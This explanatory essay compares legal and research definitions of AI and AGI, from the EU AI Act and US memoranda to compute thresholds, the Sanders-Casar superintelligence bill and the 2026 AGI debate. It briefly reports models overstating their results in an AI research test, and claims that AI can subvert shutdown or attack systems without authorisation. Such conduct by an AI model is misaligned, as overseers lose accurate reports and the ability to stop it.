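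The EU definition of AI depends mainly on the ability to infer, which the Commission calls indispensable and reads broadly. Inference covers both producing an output from an input and building the system with techniques that derive a model from data or encoded knowledge. One family of these techniques is machine learning. The Commission's examples include a spam filter that learns from emails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and language models that learn to predict the next token, where the text itself supplies the right answers. The other family uses facts and rules written down by human experts, from which a program draws conclusions, as early medical diagnosis systems did. The EU definition therefore includes some hand-built software that a strict learning test would leave out.

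Four kinds of software fall outside the definition, according to the Commission:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending how to increase them.
- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from data.
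- Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.
- Some software only improves or speeds up established mathematical methods. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here, as well as machine learning that makes a physics-based weather simulation run faster.

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it chose its moves in broadly the way the chess example describes, so one of the most famous achievements in the history of AI might not legally count as AI. Yet the Commission lists "search" among the techniques based on encoded knowledge that do count, and a chess program mostly searches. The Commission also gives early medical expert systems as an example of AI, but a later paragraph refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

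The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no complete list of AI systems is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### T9 and a neural keyboard under the EU test

T9, the 1990s phone software that looked up key presses in a dictionary, passes several parts of the test. It runs on a machine, its implicit objective is to find the word the user meant, and it offers words the user has not spelled out exactly.

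T9 predictive text probably fails the inference requirement. It filters a stored list by a fixed rule and sorts the matches by frequency, much like a database search for last month's customers. A lawyer could reply that a dictionary is a kind of encoded knowledge, and that the Commission lists "sorting, searching, matching" among the operations by which knowledge-based systems reason. But a medical expert system combines facts about a patient to reach a conclusion that nobody had stored for that patient, whereas T9 can only return a word already on its list.

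A neural keyboard easily meets the definition. Google's network learned to predict the next word from 600 million sentences, which is almost exactly the Commission's example of a language model. Its suggestions are predictions, and they change the text on the screen when somebody taps them. The network qualifies even though it is tiny and does nothing else, because none of the definition's seven parts mentions size or generality.

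Keyboards that count word pairs are harder to classify. They learn from data, but counting is a very simple form of learning. The Commission excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and all its examples are averages or similarly simple estimates. A keyboard's closest equivalent would be suggesting the most common word in the language every time. A model that uses the previous four words does far better than that, so it probably counts as AI. If counting were treated as the basic rule instead, the count-based keyboard would be excluded, while the neural one would still count as AI because its first suggestion was right slightly more often.

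### Should performance decide what counts as AI?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, thinks performance is the wrong test. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) criticises wording in the guidelines that places some systems outside the definition "due to its performance", even though they technically rely on machine learning. ICCL was responding to the first version, published in February 2025, but the July version keeps that wording.

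The Commission's exclusion applies to any system whose performance a basic rule could achieve, whatever method the system actually uses. Suppose a bakery sells 40, 50 and 60 loaves on three successive Mondays and bakes the average, 50, on the fourth. The exclusion reasonably keeps this calculation outside the AI Act. On a literal reading, it would also exclude a neural network that forecast the bakery's sales no better than the average. The same network could count as an AI system under the Act after an update that made it more accurate.

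This matters more when the software makes decisions about people. A city might train a neural network to flag suspicious benefit claims, only for it to be no more accurate than assuming that every claim carries the average risk. Read literally, the guidelines would put that network outside the Act because it works badly. But an inaccurate fraud detector needs regulating at least as much as an accurate one. Excluding averages by name would have exempted the bakery without creating this problem.

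ICCL also objects to using a technique's age as evidence. The Commission suggests that a system may be no more than basic data processing if people have used it in an established way for many years. This comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance, since software would stop counting as AI once it became familiar. It also fits poorly with the Commission's own examples, which include spam filters that learn from labelled emails, a technology in everyday use for over twenty years.

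The remaining dispute is about logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by giving a weight to each relevant fact. ICCL argues that the Commission excludes it only where it helps to speed up or approximate other calculations, and that the Act applies when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. ICCL relies on the Commission's distinction between adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently and adjustments to its model for making decisions. ICCL's reading seems better, because the Act's stricter rules are largely about decisions that affect people, and wrongly losing a benefit harms an applicant just as much when the method is old. However, the wording is loose enough for a company to argue the opposite.

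### Most AI systems have no duties under the Act

Whether a keyboard meets the definition may make little practical difference. The Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Act bans some practices, regulates systems in areas it classifies as high-risk, and sets transparency requirements for a few other types of system. For example, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

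These categories depend mainly on what people use a system for. Software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it can do nothing else, while a much more capable chatbot that suggests recipes only has to make clear that it is a machine. The Act would normally impose no duties for an ordinary keyboard. Despite the Act's wide definition, the EU does not regulate every spam filter. Hiring software is subject to heavy duties because of its use, whether or not it is advanced.

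### Word processors in US government offices

American rules for government purchases deal with embedded features directly. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued them in April 2025 in a memorandum known as M-25-22. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, follows a statute that leaves out "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". To decide whether a product qualifies for this exception, an agency has to ask two questions:

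- Is the product widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for the agency?
- Does the product have substantial purposes or functions other than AI, rather than AI as a primary one?

The memorandum's example is a word processor. A common commercial one with AI that suggests text or corrects spelling and grammar probably falls within the exception, so the agency can buy it without following these rules. If people use the word processor primarily for its AI, the rules probably apply.

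By the same reasoning, an agency would not have to treat the ordinary phones it buys as AI just because of their keyboards. A chatbot subscription would be covered even though the public can buy it, because AI is its main purpose. An agent that a company had adapted to process an agency's tax files would also be covered, because the public can't buy that version and AI is its main purpose.

The test applies to the whole product, so like any such test, it can overlook a powerful AI feature inside an ordinary program. A word processor with a button that sends text to a powerful general model still has plenty of non-AI functions, and could qualify for the exception as easily as one with a spelling checker. A product's status may also change without a new purchase. If a software update adds a general assistant and staff begin to use the program mostly for that, an exempt product could become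 one that "is primarily used for its AI functionality".

For AI that the memorandum covers, contracts must permanently prohibit suppliers from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum does not impose this ban on an exempt word processor, even though it may handle thousands of confidential documents and its suggestion feature may process every line. Vought points out that more general federal policies still apply, so the documents still have some protection.

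M-25-21, a companion memorandum on how agencies use AI, defines AI more broadly. It doesn't exclude a system for having few parameters, using a particular type of model or learning from little data. Google's keyboard network, with its 1.4 million parameters, would count as AI. A plain regression model would too, regardless of its age or performance, which avoids the difficulty with the EU guidelines. M-25-21 does exclude software that follows only rules written by people, so T9 would still not count.

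As in the EU, the stricter requirements in M-25-21 depend on how AI is used. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as civil rights, access to housing or jobs, health or public safety. An agency may therefore have to supervise even a very simple AI system closely if it is used for such decisions, while another system may be too minor to concern its buyers.

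### Counting the computation used in training

Lawmakers who want to single out powerful models usually start from how much computation went into training them. The unit is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

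The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In separate guidelines from July 2025, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. This is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, and an unusually versatile model below it could still qualify. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties.

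The Act itself sets a higher line, at 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk", and the developer must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line as posing systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about these models when they release them and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenues over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

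Predictive text is nowhere near any of these lines. Suppose that Google's keyboard network trained on 10 billion tokens. This is a generous assumption, since 600 million sentences of about four words each would contain only 2.4 billion words. Then:

6 × 1,400,000 × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10^16 operations

That is more than a million times below 10^23 and over a billion times below California's threshold. Using the 34 million parameters that Cook estimated for Apple's 2023 keyboard would bring the total to about 2 × 10^18, still around 50,000 times below the EU's threshold. A law with thresholds like these would not cover the keyboards, whatever the merits of the claim that AI is already too widespread to restrict.

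Newer writing tools are much closer to the threshold of 10^23 training operations. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of the smallest in Apple's 2026 family, would cross it after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters shows how far apart the three thresholds are.

| Line | What it marks | Training tokens needed by a model with 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
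| 10^23 operations | EU: presumed to be a general-purpose model, if it also generates language, images or video | About 170 billion |
| 10^25 operations | EU: presumed to pose systemic risk | About 17 trillion |
| 10^26 operations | California: frontier model | About 170 trillion |

Training computation is useful as a legal threshold mainly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is an imperfect measure of ability. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a small model can pick up many of a stronger model's skills by training on its answers. The threshold also stays fixed as models improve. A model that crossed California's threshold in 2025 will still legally be a "frontier model" when dozens of better ones exist, unless the legislature changes the definition.

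An American executive order of June 2026 uses a test of ability instead. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), government agencies are to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

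This avoids treating a model as dangerous merely because it was expensive, but it addresses only one kind of danger. A broadly capable model that was poor at hacking would not be covered, while a specialised hacking model might be. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. A company can count its own computing operations, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

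### A ban on machines that "match or exceed" people

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 and which Congress has not passed. In their own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define artificial superintelligence in two alternative ways:

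- an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to reach that level;
- an AI system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" makes a large difference because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the usual one, has to exceed people greatly. Most researchers would call a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks AGI. Descriptions of the bill have been inconsistent on this point. Cappelletti (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's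 office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

A system that scored exactly 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues would match an educated adult in all ten domains without being better in any. The summary's wording would ban such a system, but the phrase "smarter than any human" would not cover it.

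The summary also doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with, or across how broad a range of tasks. On the loosest reading, the ban would cover the ChatGPT of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated as equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. On the strictest reading, which compares a system with the best human experts in nearly everything, the ban might not yet apply to any system. The phrase about easy modification adds uncertainty, because a company can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a few tools.

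Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill covers existing systems because, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has the traits they want to ban. This is plausible both for the definition's "match or exceed" wording and for the specific abilities the sponsors call dangerous, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of those abilities, whereas the statement from Sanders's office lists systems that have them among those the bill would outlaw.

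The sponsors could reply that they mean to affect today's industry. The same bill would pause advanced AI development until the new agency had rules in place, and a ban that took effect only after a machine had outgrown human control would come too late. Critics would therefore have to show both that the bill covers current models and that those models do not pose the danger that justifies it.

The objection is stronger as a point about fair warning. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Engineers should be able to tell beforehand whether a system is legal, and the phrase "a broad range of domains" does little to help them. The term "superintelligence" also leads voters to imagine a machine far beyond anything in use, when the summary's definition may include products they already use.

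The wording about disempowerment is closer to what worries the sponsors. Like Carlsmith's definition, it covers systems based on the power they could gain, so it would exclude most capable but harmless software. But it would be hard to apply, because directly testing whether a system can overthrow a government would be unsafe.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A better definition would not resolve that objection. The Sanders-Casar bill is at least clear about keyboards, which it does not cover because predictive text does not match people across a broad range of tasks.

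### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

Weeks after the bill's announcement, the White House gave almost the same word a much wider meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

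*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order's new term, SI, means whatever federal law already defines as AI. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. It adds that such systems perceive an environment, use automated analysis to turn those perceptions into models, and use the models to formulate options.

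A neural keyboard fits this description reasonably well. It takes in what people type, uses a model built by automated analysis of text, and offers three options for the next word. A spam filter fits too. Both are now Super Intelligence in the official vocabulary of the US executive branch. If Senator Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence used the term this way, the ban would cover autocorrect.

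The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects organisations to need two vocabularies, because state laws, contracts and companies' internal policies will still use "AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

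Federal agencies have dropped the term "AI" unevenly. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the change, reports 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov on October 2 and none on October 29. More than two months after the order, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the twelve projects it listed still had "AI" in their names.

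The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to send the president proposed legislation that would define Super Intelligence and perhaps change the statutory definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by December 6, when Giella still gave the existing statute as the definition. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't require him to publish the proposal. Congress would have to pass the legislation before the law changed.

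Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. Such a statute would restore something like the word's older meaning, but agencies would then need another name for keyboards, spam filters and everything else below that level. Under the order, they must stop using the obvious candidate, "artificial intelligence".

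## Has general AI already been built?

Researchers have been arguing since at least 2023 about whether general AI exists, and any claim about how far it has spread depends on the answer. More than a billion people use chatbots, and they all have general AI already if chatbots qualify, but otherwise perhaps nobody has it yet.

### The case for yes

In October 2023, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the textbook author Peter Norvig published an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued mainly from breadth. Earlier AI systems did the one task their developers had trained them for, while the chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and attempt new tasks from instructions alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer,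 although any phone far outperforms it. They expected later generations to see those flawed chatbots as the first general AI.

The comparison works if "general" means able to attempt almost anything, however badly, but not if the definition requires human-level ability. GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, scored only 27% on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a bolder claim in the journal Nature in 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* argued that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they began by saying that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people. Nor does it need to move around.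 The physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

They then looked for evidence at three levels of difficulty:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
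- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that the third was unnecessary because few people reach it. Models have since begun to contribute at that level too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude.

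Excusing the models' failings one at a time weakens the argument. Models make things up and lack bodies, but people have false memories and Stephen Hawking could barely move. An intelligent person can have any one of the models' failings, but no person has all of them. Someone who can win an olympiad medal can normally also count the chairs in a photograph and remember last week's meeting. Whether the combination matters depends on the definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match an adult in every domain at once, while Chen and colleagues don't.

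### Two replies to Chen and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that doing well on tests is not the same as having general intelligence. Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot, reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks on gullible judges. Companies also train models on benchmarks, or on very similar material, so a model that scores well may not perform as well in real situations that differ only slightly.

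They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including new ones, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, the models tended to give a confident answer, while people tended to withhold judgement.

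The point about tests is good, especially against the Turing test. The appeal to inner processes fits less well with the rest of their case. They accuse Chen and colleagues of abandoning the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition as an example of it. But Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out how an agent works inside. The pigeons fall short of that definition because they would fail at most other tasks, whatever is going on in their heads. The news study is more relevant, since unjustified confidence would lead a model to make mistakes that people avoid.

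Some of the evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is also dated. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is both famous and difficult.

*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues on different grounds, for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" now has definitions about jobs and economic value that a Turing test doesn't address, even though the two terms sound interchangeable. A reader who accepts that a chatbot has general intelligence in the everyday sense could be wrong to infer that it can replace most office workers.

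### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority noted that the company was not officially calling the model AGI, so the statement that made headlines was one executive's opinion, though few readers will have distinguished it from the company's position.

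Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman saw computer use as a possible start of the AGI era. A model with this ability operates ordinary software as a person does, so it can fill in a form or edit a spreadsheet without a special connection to each program, which opens up a great deal of office work. But OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The new model still leaves many tasks unfinished, and it is hard to tell how close either score is to human ability without office workers' scores on the same tasks.

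In Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, several specialists disputed Brockman's statement. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be "amazed" if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's own definitions. The one in its charter depends on a value judgement about which work is economically valuable. Another, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the model impressive but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

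Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also sets a higher standard than Brockman seems to. Science Friday quotes him describing AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports his proposed test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have passed it. Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual, who can't do most of what humanity has done, whereas Hassabis compares it with the full range of what human minds can do, including their best work. Both standards are "human-level", but a model can easily meet one and fail the other. Hassabis still expected AGI within two to three years.

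Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, Information Age reported. He also suggested that AGI was "sort of" here or at least close, but said that declaring it wouldn't matter. Walsh agreed with Altman's description but thought the term meant more to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

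### Games without instructions

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, follows Chollet in treating intelligence as efficient learning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

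About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. A model that needs 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 40 has learned the level from half as much experience. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline, and it beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

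Those figures come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores are much lower on the standard setup, which is the same for every company.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%, apparently |

The figures for the three newer models on the standard setup come from Faisal. The last figure in the table is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the setup.

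The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these changes in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing badly.

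People kept their memories when they took the test, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with them. It also matches the advice of Burnell and colleagues to test a whole system, including its built-in tools. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that the benchmark supports. ("Harness" is the developers' term for the software around a model.)

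ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and it would not consider even a perfect score enough to show AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas someone organising a family's move abroad has to deal with changing rules and people who want different things. Counting actions also does not account for what a player knew before the game, and these models have learned from far more text than anyone could read. The games are meant to be unfamiliar and to require only basic knowledge, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

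ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence of whether a model meets definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model could do an accountant's job or remember what a client said two months earlier.

The results also suggest that "chatbots" may be too broad a category. In ARC Prize's list, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 5.81% in October 2026, within weeks of models that scored over 97%. Different setups may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. If the strongest chatbots are general AI and the others aren't, we can't tell how many people have general AI without knowing which models they use.

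### Easy questions and a hard research problem

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested something close to Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with those than with text.

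Part of the fall is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of getting any question right on each independent try would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97^5). People would also score lower under such a rule, because they get tired and misread things. The questions were also chosen to expose models' weaknesses, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

Still, small error rates add up in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only about 22% of the time. A person might do no better at each step but notice the mistake and go back. The exam is most relevant to Legg's "minimal AGI", which requires the cognitive abilities that people typically have, and to the visual part of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it has little relevance to comparisons with Einstein.

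In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a method for training AI as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

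A system that fails this test could still be AGI in Legg's modest sense, because most people couldn't invent a training method either. But failure is evidence that the system doesn't meet Hassabis's standard, or Karnofsky's condition that AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a revolutionary technology. The two models that faced a fair test are no longer the strongest available, so their results are weaker evidence about today's models than about those available in the summer.

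### The strongest public models, definition by definition

The table applies the main definitions to the strongest public models of early December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. "Undecidable as worded" means people could agree completely about what the models do and still disagree about whether they meet the definition.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: the general competence of an individual person | Met | Expert results in many fields, and the definition tolerates gaps |
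| Morris and colleagues: "Emerging AGI" | Met | Requires only an unskilled person's level across a wide range of tasks |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI" | Undecidable as worded | No agreed list of tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks | Not met | Models still fail some easy visual tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten domains | Not met | Requires parity in every domain, including vision |
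| Burnell and colleagues: cognitive profile | Undecidable as worded | No single pass mark |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Undecidable as worded | Doesn't specify how reliable the system must be |
| Hassabis: pretty much any human cognitive task | Not met | Gaps in both perception and original research |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Undecidable as worded | No threshold, and nobody can compute the score |
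| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not met | The best score on the standard setup is 81.2% |
| *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* | Undecidable as worded | No list of important tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Undecidable as worded | "Most economically valuable work" has no agreed measure |
| Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee: half of all useful work | Not met | People still do most of it |
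| Karnofsky: a change like the industrial revolution | Not met | No change on that scale has happened yet |

Some of these verdicts are open to challenge. Those that depend on vision rely heavily on an exam designed to expose models' weaknesses. Someone who accepts the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3 would also say that the models have passed the test and that only the phrase "any skill" remains in doubt.

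It is also hard to say whether current models meet the charter's definition. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd judged in early 2026 that they clearly didn't, because employers would have to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. "Almost any job" is stricter than the charter's "most economically valuable work", so his verdict depends partly on how he reads the definition. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from real occupations, would be the obvious evidence, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra at its launch.

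Todd's other evidence shows how quickly a "no" can go out of date. His list of gaps included frontier models' inability to finish a children's Pokémon game, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Other items, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days, are harder to test than finishing a game.

Todd also worries about the consequences if people accept too readily that AGI has already been built. If they think chatbots are AGI and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never such a big deal. They might then be unprepared for a system that could do almost everything a person can, which would act more like a huge new supply of workers than like a tool.

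### Can more evidence settle the question?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that evidence about what models can do won't be enough to settle this question. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept", such as democracy. Two people might agree about a country's elections, courts and newspapers but disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about free elections and the other about equal influence. Calling a country a democracy both describes and praises it, so learning more about the country doesn't end the disagreement.

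"Intelligence" has some of the same features. Calling a system intelligent is partly a compliment, and people value different abilities. In Aguilera Briones' view, learning efficiency, likeness to an educated adult and success at paid work are different quantities, not different estimates of the same one. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, their critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted.

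As an example, Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many tasks. Of the several kinds of definition applied, only the loosest, based on performance in a chosen set of tasks, supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, human mental tests or learning efficiency did not. Under the economic kind, the result was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour.

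One can reply that each precise definition still gives an answer, just as a thermometer shows 19 degrees even when people disagree about whether the room is warm. The demonstration relies on this, since most of the definitions gave an answer when applied.

New evidence can also change those verdicts. The case against AGI on learning efficiency was based partly on the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, in which the best entry solved only 24%. The 2026 winner reached 91.25%, according to Faisal, so anyone who answered "no" because of the 2025 result would now need another reason.

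A sufficiently capable system would probably meet most definitions of AGI. Hardly anyone would deny that a system was AGI if it outdid every person at every mental task, including learning new ones, just as hardly anyone thinks a phone keyboard qualifies. Today's strongest models fall between the two, where the choice of definition matters most. The contested-concept argument therefore explains the present dispute well but doesn't show that the dispute must be permanent. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

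The reply leaves open which definition to use. To choose one, Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, and who can check it. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and benefits commercially if people believe its models meet it. Its 2025 agreement with Microsoft required outside experts to verify any declaration of AGI, but that requirement had apparently lapsed by the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

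## How many people and firms already use AI?

Surveys since late 2024 have put the share of Americans who use AI between about a third and 99%, and the share of American firms between under 10% and over 70%. AI use has grown in that time, but most of the differences come from how pollsters worded their questions and whom they asked.

### 36% and 99% in the same survey

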